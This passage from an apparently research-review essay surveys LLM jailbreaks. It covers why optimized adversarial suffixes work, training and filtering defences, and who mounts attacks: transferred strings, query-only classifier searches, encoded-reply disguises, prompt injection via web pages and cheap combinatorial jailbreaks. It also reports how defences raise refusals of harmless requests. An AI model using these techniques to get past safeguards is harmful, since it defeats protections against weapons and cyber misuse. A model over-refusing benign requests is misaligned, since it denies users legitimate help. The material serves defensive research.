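These researchers designed their strings to preserve a meaning or produce a particular text. A jailbreak suffix comes from a search for compliance, so it doesn't have to carry a comparable meaning. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by optimizing suffixes on harmless examples to impose a style of reply. On Llama 2 7B, two such suffixes each imposed their style on almost nine in ten harmless requests. One also overrode refusal for about two thirds of harmful requests, although the search had used no harmful text, while the other did not override refusal for any.

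They also worked in the opposite direction and found that some suffixes optimized on harmful examples gave replies to harmless requests a recognizable style, such as that of a computer program. A suffix can therefore carry a trait that the model learned in ordinary training, and that trait can compete with refusal. But the suffix that imposed its style without affecting refusal shows that a strong feature is not enough to override it. The experiment also does not show that most jailbreak suffixes have such a feature. An agreeable, well-structured reply may simply be a style that seldom appears with refusal in the training data.

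### Evidence that the strings are foreign to the model

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, provide the most detailed evidence for the noise account. They searched for 20-token gibberish prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models reproduce 800 given texts, a quarter of them toxic. For comparison, they asked the models in plain English to repeat each text. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with average log-probabilities converted into a typical probability per target token.

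| Target text | Reproduced exactly after gibberish | Probability per token, plain instruction | Probability per token, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40% | 15% | 55% |
| News headlines | 29% | 15% | 44% |
| Company emails | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Toxic sentences | 55% | 8% | 62% |

The toxic sentences were the least probable of the four kinds of text after a plain instruction, as safety training intends, but the most probable after gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou infer that safety training does not extend to inputs so unlike its data. The comparison does not prove that the training had no effect at all, because short and predictable targets were much easier to obtain, and the toxic sentences were among the more predictable. Still, if safety training had protected strongly against gibberish, the toxic sentences should not have been the easiest to elicit.

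Cherepanova and Zou also mapped the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt. Gibberish prompts, natural prompts and strings of random tokens formed separate clusters. The model assigned the gibberish probabilities as low as those of random tokens, but the gibberish was not random. Prompts for Wikipedia texts often contained fragments such as "wiki", even though these never appeared in the target texts, so the search had apparently found an association that the model learned in pretraining.

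*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports the same combination for gradient-based jailbreaks. They are far out of distribution, even compared with text of very similar meaning, and unsupervised clustering separates them easily without any labels marking which inputs are attacks. Yet the attacks also resemble the outputs they produce in meaning, and the paper describes them as "bugs" that induce "features".

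### What would tell the accounts apart

Separate clusters are weak evidence for the noise account, since they show only that the model represents an input differently. Zulu text might also form its own cluster in a model trained mostly on English, without being meaningless. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that small classifiers reading only a few of a model's internal values could reliably distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with a similar effect. They then set those values to zero. In most layers, this disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally, whereas it should have disrupted optimized prompts much more if they depended on a separate mechanism.

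Fragility is just as hard to interpret. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation from prompts for Llama 2 made 97% fail. Ordinary sentences usually keep their meaning without a comma. But their test required the model to reproduce a text exactly, so a slightly different reply counted as a failure. Non-robust features are also fragile by definition in the framework of Ilyas and colleagues. Testing which edits preserve a string's effect is more informative. If replacing a token with a related word preserves the effect but replacing it with an unrelated word doesn't, the token's meaning probably matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues found this for some tokens, though not for the filler.

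Transfer is the best of the three tests, because in Nakkiran's experiment a new model learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. A string that works only on the model it was optimized against is probably exploiting a quirk of that model. It is less secure to infer that a string carries meaning because it transfers, since noise could also transfer between models that have the same gaps. Two models trained on much the same text may have such gaps, for example because the same rare tokens hardly occur in either's data. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that optimized prompts tend to contain rare tokens, and suggest that models may have learned too little about some of them.

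By this test, jailbreak suffixes are a mixture, since those of Zou and colleagues transferred and those of Hu and colleagues mostly did not. Zou and colleagues searched against two models at once. This probably favours features, because quirks of one model do not help on the other. Nakkiran instead required the other classifiers to stay correct, and found bugs.

A stronger test would repeat the relabelling experiment with refusals. Researchers could train a new model on harmless tasks in which optimized suffixes are the only cue to one kind of reply, then check whether natural text also prompts that kind of reply. If it did, the suffixes would contain something that also occurs in ordinary language. Duan and colleagues' fine-tuning came close to this test, but their strings contained words from the original instructions, which could have provided the same information.

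### Unfamiliar text, familiar features

The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which the string as a whole is unlike anything in the training data but produces internal activity that the model also uses for ordinary text. This would explain why gibberish forms its own cluster and still leads to fluent, relevant output. It also fits the finding of Arditi and colleagues that an optimized suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, which is within the range seen in normal use. On this view, safety training did not anticipate the string because the text is unfamiliar, but the model's response depends on the familiar features that the string activates.

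The accounts lead to different expectations about defence. If the strings are only noise, better training, with less overfitting and wider coverage, should eventually remove most of them, which Engstrom and colleagues say would be good news. An attacker would need a new search for each model, and filtering out strange text would lose little, because such text would have no legitimate use.

If the strings express features, fixing errors in training will not be enough, because the features an attacker exploits are also useful for ordinary tasks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that robust training works by preventing a classifier from using some useful features, which can reduce its accuracy. A chatbot needs to answer in a structured style, so developers cannot simply remove that ability. They would have to train the chatbot to refuse harmful requests in every style. Attacks should also transfer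 between models more often than if the strings were noise, and a filter for strange text could fail because a fluent prompt might activate the same feature.

If the mixed view is right, a filter would stop many current strings, but attackers could look for more natural text with the same internal effect. A defence that acts on that effect, such as the loss of the refusal signal, should cover both kinds of input. But the same effect also occurs in harmless conversations, so blocking it too readily would make the model refuse ordinary requests.

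## How far can training and filtering close the gap?

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests whatever text surrounds them, or check the text going into and out of the model. Either way, the defence has to handle both strange strings unlike anything in the safety data and ordinary wordings that the data missed.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Models that refuse plain requests about equally well can differ greatly in how much they resist optimized strings. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) used gradient-guided search to find adversarial suffixes for models trained on preference pairs and for models trained only to imitate example answers. After 100 search steps, the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the models trained by imitation, but not at all on two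 of the preference-trained models, Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B.

The researchers made one of the weaker models by training the pretrained Llama 2 on replies from its chat version. This copy refused plain harmful requests more reliably than Starling did, yet the search quickly found suffixes that worked on it. It learned to refuse from the chat model's replies but did not acquire the chat model's resistance to such suffixes.

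It is less clear that preference training caused the difference. Meade and colleagues made only one comparison between versions with the same starting model and the same data. That model had 1.3 billion weights, and the preference-trained version was as vulnerable as the other. They suggest the model was too small or had too little data. The resistant models had also been through far more development, and people had tested several of them extensively for weaknesses.

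A failed search also doesn't prove that no suffix exists. Arditi and colleagues reported that gradient-guided suffixes succeeded on 34.5% of requests to the same Llama 2 7B chat model. Part of the difference may be that Meade and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests and stopped each search after 24 hours.

### Training against the worst case

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

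$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr) \right]$$

For each training input x with correct answer y, the inner part searches for the permitted change δ that gives the model f the largest error L. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error. The developer has to define the set of permitted changes T(x) in advance, which requires an explicit threat model.

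The earlier linear example, in which ordinary training never changed the weights that pointed off the data, shows why this can help. Suppose an attacker may now move each input a distance ε. The worst step is directly against the weights, and it lowers the margin from y(w·x) to m = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖. The gradient of the error becomes

$$\nabla_w L(m) = L'(m)\left( y\,x \;-\; \varepsilon\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \right).$$

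L′ is negative, so each update adds a multiple of the training input and subtracts a small multiple of the weights. The part of the weights that the training inputs don't add to therefore shrinks, which makes the model less sensitive to input changes in directions the training data doesn't cover.

### Perturbing numbers instead of words

For a language model, T(x) could be the set of all twenty-token suffixes. The developer would then have to run the attacker's search for each training example and repeat it as the model changed. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, estimate that one such search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, the first method to train successfully on strings found by such a search, saved computation by updating them only once every several training steps.

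Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The search can shift each embedding by any vector up to a fixed length. It can follow the gradient directly because the result doesn't have to correspond to a real token. Each adversarial example took about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and training as a whole took 299 times less.

The continuous and discrete sets contain different inputs. A suffix adds real tokens, which can be as strange as the attacker likes, and leaves the request unchanged. A perturbed embedding stays close to the original request but usually doesn't correspond to any text. Training on one set therefore doesn't obviously protect against the other.

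The training objective has three terms:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,\hat y)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_u,\,y_u)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\bigr]$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, ŷ is a harmful reply, and δ is the perturbation that the search found to make ŷ likely. The first term makes the refusal more probable despite the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything.

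On models from five families, this training substantially reduced the success of gradient-guided suffixes and of two methods that generate more natural jailbreaks. Each test used only 40 harmful requests. Other researchers perturb the activations in a model's hidden layers, or remove its refusal signal during training so it must learn to refuse by other means.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical account of why the protection carries over to real tokens. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from a list of worked examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last few examples. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. The limit also depends on the embedding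 table, which should not stretch any direction much more than the others. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching gave six real language models a better balance between robustness and usefulness. However, the theorem concerns predicting numbers, and reducing the upper limit on the error does not guarantee a lower error.

### Search and coverage

Hu and colleagues, whose attacks on undefended models appeared earlier, argue that improving the search addresses only half of the problem. The quantity that a developer wants to minimize is the population robust risk, the average worst-case error over everything people might write:

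$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Bigl[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

In practice, the developer averages over a fixed set of training prompts. The defence can fail because the search around each prompt misses the worst perturbation, or because the prompts are a poor sample of the distribution q. Even an exhaustive search near a request in the present tense may not produce the same request in the past tense.

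Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, starts from harmful replies to 100 kinds of request. A diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given reply, writes 1,000 prompts for each kind. The researchers keep the 16 per kind that draw the most harmful replies from the model they want to defend. They then run continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts, with a penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original ones.

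A theorem accompanies the method. Let R_diff be the robust risk when the prompts come from the diffusion model instead of real text. If the error never exceeds M in size, then

$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}} \rvert \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average total variation distance between the real prompts that precede a harmful reply and the ones the diffusion model writes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The proof uses the fact that the average of a quantity between −M and M can differ between two distributions by at most 2M times their distance.

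With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. But nobody can measure ε for real text, and at ε = 1 the bound is 2M, which would hold for any two distributions. The theorem also doesn't account for the selection step, which keeps fewer than 2% of the prompts. It is therefore more useful as motivation for the method than as a prediction of the results.

The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests. Without a defence, suffixes succeeded on 39% of them and sampled prompts on 98%. The last column counts a request if any of five attacks succeeded on it. The five attacks include repeated direct requests and automated rewording.

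| Defence | Optimized suffix | Random garbling | Sampled natural-looking prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Continuous training combined with searched strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Rerouting of harmful internal activity | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Training on sampled prompts alone | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

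Continuous adversarial training nearly eliminated the attacks that use strange text, even though it included neither suffixes nor garbled requests. It barely affected the sampled prompts. Training on sampled prompts alone cut their success rate to 23% but left that of garbling at 88%. Only the combination did well on both, with an overall attack success rate of 36%, compared with 77% for the strongest earlier method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding rates were 18% and 75%.

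Making a model robust to off-distribution inputs and covering the natural ones are therefore separate tasks. The results also agree with Stutz and colleagues' findings on images, where more data reduced errors on the manifold but had little effect on the success of unrestricted attacks.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same sampling procedure. Testing with natural text from a different source, such as human testers or translations, might reveal more gaps than the 32% figure reflects.

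Further experiments also suggest that coverage matters. As the number of sampled prompts for each kind of request rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the sampled attacks fell from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective, the share of attacks the model resisted fell from 78% to 39%. They conclude that the training prompts must resemble natural text that leads to harmful replies. But they ranked the prompts by their effect on the model they were defending, so the better results may come simply from training on that model's own weaknesses.

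### Giving more weight to hard examples

Another way to change the objective is to concentrate on the training examples that the model handles worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called WARDEN. Instead of minimizing the average adversarial error, they minimize the largest average that any moderate reweighting of the training examples could produce. In effect, example i receives a weight of

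$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}},$$

where Lᵢ is its error and τ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. Suppose three examples have an error of 1 and a fourth has an error of 4. With τ = 10, the fourth gets 31% of the weight, not much more than an equal share. With τ = 1, it gets 87%.

The gains were largest where the original training had left the most weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 44% to 21% with one form of continuous training, and from 10% to 6% with another. A moderate limit on the reweighting gave the best results.

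WARDEN addresses coverage only narrowly, because it limits its reweighting with a distance measure that is infinite for any distribution containing something outside the training set. It can therefore give more weight to a past-tense request that is already in the data, but cannot add a missing one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

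### Teaching a model to ignore the wrapping

A model that complies with a jailbreak will often refuse the harmful request inside it when someone asks plainly. Consistency training uses the model's own response to the plain request as the target for the disguised version. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions. The output version trains the model to write the same reply to both prompts. The activation version trains it to process them alike, by minimizing

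$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{disguised request}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{plain request}) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here h is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h⁰ is its value in the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The activation version did much worse than the output version, even though it seems well suited to jailbreaks that add text after the request. In those attacks, the shared ending may be little more than the closing template markers, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes act on Gemma 2 2B through those tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and 5.7% after output training. On one of those sets, output training reduced the rate from 67.8% to 2.9%.

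This approach needs no labels for harmful replies and no search during training, but people still have to design the disguises. It also assumes that the model responds well to the plain request. A model that answered a harmful question when asked directly would learn to answer the disguised versions too.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training replies come from. The output version used by Irpan and colleagues generates its target replies once, before training. In the newer method, the model answers the disguised request itself at every step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token of the answer. The penalty for token yₜ is

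$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \text{disguised}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \text{plain}).$$

If the model has a one-in-two chance of beginning with "Sure" and the frozen copy has a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty is about 13. If both would begin with a refusal, the penalty is close to zero.

On a fixed set of held-out jailbreaks, both methods cut success rates from 32–38% to 0–4%. They differed more against a language model trained to attack each defended model. This attacker succeeded on 97% of requests to undefended models, an average of 5% after the older method, and 1% or less after the newer one. The older method also reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the newer method preserved much more of the model's ability.

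The tests used jailbreaks in ordinary language, so they provide no direct evidence about meaningless suffixes. The formula also suggests a weakness, because the frozen copy scores each token given the words before it. If the copy's own default is shallow, the penalty would mostly correct the opening of the reply and leave the default shallow.

### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

All these methods make refusal more likely, including refusal of some harmless requests. XSTest, a common benchmark for this problem, contains harmless requests that look harmful. Llama-3-8B's compliance score on it fell from 0.660 before distributional adversarial training to 0.464 afterwards, or roughly 20 more refusals for every 100 such requests. Ordinary continuous training also gave 0.464, so the distributional version improved coverage without reducing compliance further on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B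 it did reduce compliance further, with the score falling from 0.748 to 0.544 under continuous training and to 0.464 under the distributional version.

Hu and colleagues could make their model refuse fewer harmless requests by strengthening the penalty for changing its answers to them. But when compliance was close to the original level, the model was only about as robust as those from earlier methods. Of the defences they tested, only the rerouting method kept the full XSTest score, 0.672, and its developers had used XSTest in training.

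Tests of general knowledge hardly detect the problem. Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before distributional training and 63.9% after it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had missed a similar problem because they used the chat template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. When the template was used for both, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests written in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones in its training data, because it had partly learned to refuse the style itself.

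Making a model more robust can also make it refuse more harmless requests. One variant of WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the model then answered only 26 of 40 simple harmless requests. With a second variant, 4.5% of attacks succeeded and the model answered all 40. In the consistency experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output version stopped more jailbreaks than the activation version, but the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the activation version. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data, as developers usually do, would reduce the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

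### Filtering improbable text

If optimized strings lie far from natural text, a developer could leave the model alone and reject the strings. The usual measure of how improbable a language model finds a text is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

which is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model faces at each token. Natural text with about twenty plausible choices per token has a perplexity of 20, while a meaningless string can score in the thousands.

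A filter that gives the whole prompt a single perplexity score can miss a short adversarial suffix. If 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the full prompt's perplexity is only about 37. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a filter that scores the prompt in separate windows, so that a strange passage stands out.

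Such a filter rejects nearly everything an unrestricted search might find, but the number of strings that could still pass is far too large for anyone to check. A string of n tokens has a perplexity of at most k only if its probability is at least k^(−n). The probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1, so at most k^n of them can pass a filter with threshold k. With a threshold of 100 and twenty tokens, at most 10^40 strings can pass, out of the roughly 10^102 that the Llama 3 vocabulary allows.

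An attacker can search for strings that pass a perplexity filter by making low perplexity one of the search's goals. In 2023 this worked poorly, and the gradient-guided method succeeded less often as fluency received more weight. Attackers could also shorten the string, and the filters sometimes flagged harmless prompts. Thompson and Sklar's later success with fluent strings suggests that the difficulty was partly due to the search method.

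Natural jailbreaks avoid the filter without any such effort. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 fluent attack attempts at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that succeeded. Its inventors had warned that it would not catch prompts written by people, so the paper attributes the failure to how developers deploy the filter rather than to its design.

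A perplexity filter, which follows from the data-manifold account, is well suited to catching meaningless suffixes. It is less suited to catching garbled requests, because people who misspell words or write in less common languages also send text that looks improbable. A threshold low enough to stop every garbled attack would probably block some of these users.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

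A classifier trained to recognize harmful content doesn't depend on the text being strange. It can also check the model's reply, which must be readable to be useful to the attacker, even when the prompt is gibberish. Filtering replies therefore reduces much of the problem to recognizing harmful content in ordinary text.

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this separation. Some spread a request through harmless-looking material, so the prompt classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the reply classifier did not receive. These disguises made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise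 and to 32.3% with another.

The 2026 versions evaluate each reply together with its prompt while the model is writing the reply. To save computation, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that uses the protected model's internal activity, which the model has already computed. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

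Anthropic paid people to find a single method that would get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table lists a breach as serious if one method got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
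|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the evidence for better robustness rests on very few breaches. Testers found 13 serious breaches of the oldest system in 695,000 attempts and one of the newest in 198,000. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. Stronger evidence is that in an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a way to get answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

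The probe and the separate classifier also make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. An attacker who finds a string that changes the model's behaviour still has to get the resulting answer past both.

The refusal rate of 0.05% of exchanges is not comparable with the XSTest scores because it covers a month of all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of which had nothing to do with weapons, whereas XSTest consists entirely of borderline cases. The 0.05% also includes any justified refusals. A classifier covering fraud, harassment and every other harm would have to classify far more borderline requests.

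Most of these tests measured what paid participants could find. Expert testers outside the programme found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage system without the probe. But Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

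## Who, or what, would search for such inputs?

The testers who got past Anthropic's two-stage classifier had expertise, time and automated tools. Many people who want a forbidden answer have none of these, and some don't need them because they can run a model without safeguards. How much effort the search takes and what kind of text it produces depend largely on what the searcher can see and change.

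| Searcher | Access | Main cost | Likely form of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone holding open weights | Everything inside the model | Very little | Often none, because editing the model is easier |
| Someone transferring strings to a closed model | The weights of a different model | Computing, and many strings that fail to transfer | A searched string, preferably close to natural text |
| Someone with only query access | Replies, or just whether the system blocked the input | Hundreds of thousands of queries, and the risk of a ban | A searched passage combined with a hand-written jailbreak |
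| A person writing by hand | A chat window | Minutes to hours of skilled work | Role-play, false claims, long conversations |
| An AI system running the search | Any of the above | Computing | Fluent or meaningless text, depending on the goal it receives |

### Open weights and transferred strings

A person who has downloaded an open model seldom needs an optimized string. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques can remove an open model's refusals with few resources, and users can switch off any additional safeguards. One such technique is erasing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. The developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, to write harmful requests for testing commercial models.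 Attackers who use open models give up some capability, since these models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months in late 2025.

Optimized strings are more useful to an attacker who has a model's weights but can't edit the copy under attack. For example, a company might build an email assistant on an open model. The sender of a malicious email can't change the company's software, but can download the same model and use its gradients to look for text that the assistant will obey. Gradient-guided search was designed for this situation, where the attacker can inspect the whole model but controls only a few lines of its input.

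An attacker targeting a closed model can run the search on an open one and hope that the string transfers. The closed model's provider sees only the finished string, so monitoring has little to detect. The method is unreliable because many strings do not transfer. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that were found on small open models and "transferred straight to frontier systems". If transfer depends on features that both models learned from similar text, this attacker has a reason to prefer strings that resemble natural language.

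### Searching through queries alone

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated search that needs to know only whether the system blocked each input. The institute, a government body, used it against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had faced 3,700 hours of human testing with only one fully successful attack. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. It raised the average score on unseen questions about biological misuse from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% when combined with basic prompting strategies. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the search took about 800,000 queries and cost $210, and the average score reached 75.6%.

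The text found by search targeted only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the institute used a basic jailbreak that people had found, which it describes as much easier to develop. Random garbling worked on undefended models, but purely random text failed even against basic classifiers.

Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent, so money is a minor obstacle. Expertise is a larger one, because the institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attacker also has to avoid being noticed. At one query a second, 660,000 queries take more than a week, and the search triggers many flags. The institute used accounts exempt from bans and expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

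The refusals triggered by such a search could make it conspicuous. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If those refusals were spread at random, an account that sent 1,000 messages would average half a refusal, and only about one such account in six billion would get ten or more. Real refusals aren't random, and a virologist will get more of them than a poet, so ten don't prove bad intent, but thousands would be hard to explain innocently.

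An attacker could spread the search over many accounts. If half the queries triggered flags and each account could survive 100 flags, 660,000 queries would require 3,300 accounts. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a system that checks each query separately ignores the attacker's earlier queries. This monitoring does not stop a string that someone found offline and sends once.

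### Attacks written by people and by AI systems

People who write attacks by hand usually produce text a reader can follow, such as the claims of permission in the Talos logs. The institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful requests. It compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first model, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

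The time needed to break a single model can vary greatly with the type of request. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes improvements in robustness to targeted investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so developers cannot count on smarter models being harder to break.

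By the time of Davies's talk in December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tested, and it continued to succeed in 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT. In another test, an AI system refused a request for a lethal mixture but gave a recipe after the team's software sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts.

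Attackers increasingly combine human ideas with automated search, and AI systems can do much of the work. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before release. Some of these models exchange several messages with the target and change their strategy based on its answers. The target passes this test only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, which becomes harder as the number of attempts grows.

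Attackers can hide instructions in third-party content, such as a web page that an AI assistant reads. According to OpenAI's figures, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 for an even chance of success at the lower rate and about 330 at the higher one. That is a large improvement, but software that writes and sends attempts automatically could easily make 330.

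AI agents can also improve the search methods themselves. *Claudini*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that agents such as Claude Code developed attack algorithms that beat existing ones. The best success rate rose from below 50% to 80% against one OpenAI safety model and from 82% to 100% against another hardened model. Attacks that now take specialists months to develop may therefore take less of their time. An AI attacker can also write large amounts of fluent text, so a developer who plans only for meaningless strings would miss much of what it could produce.

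### Prices of breaking deployed models

Published defences often look stronger than they are because their developers tested them against a fixed list of attacks. In October 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the price of a cheaper kind of search. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, appeals to false authority, and text encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one of five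 domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
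| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet the expert and the random search did best on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones. Many of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, so an attacker wouldn't have to invent them.

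The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that it does not certify a model as secure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do, but that could still be 300,000 out of 100 million. All the dollar figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

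Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts its attack to the target's responses or internal activity, including gradient-guided suffixes and the institute's query-only search. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The leaderboard therefore shows that two major developers had left their models open to low-effort attacks and two had not, but it provides little evidence of how well the better-defended models would withstand an optimized search. The team's automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, and the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

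Jailbreaks still occasionally work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a rate of 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests about biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. At 1.4%, fifty independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. But one success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, because a weapons project requires answers to many questions.

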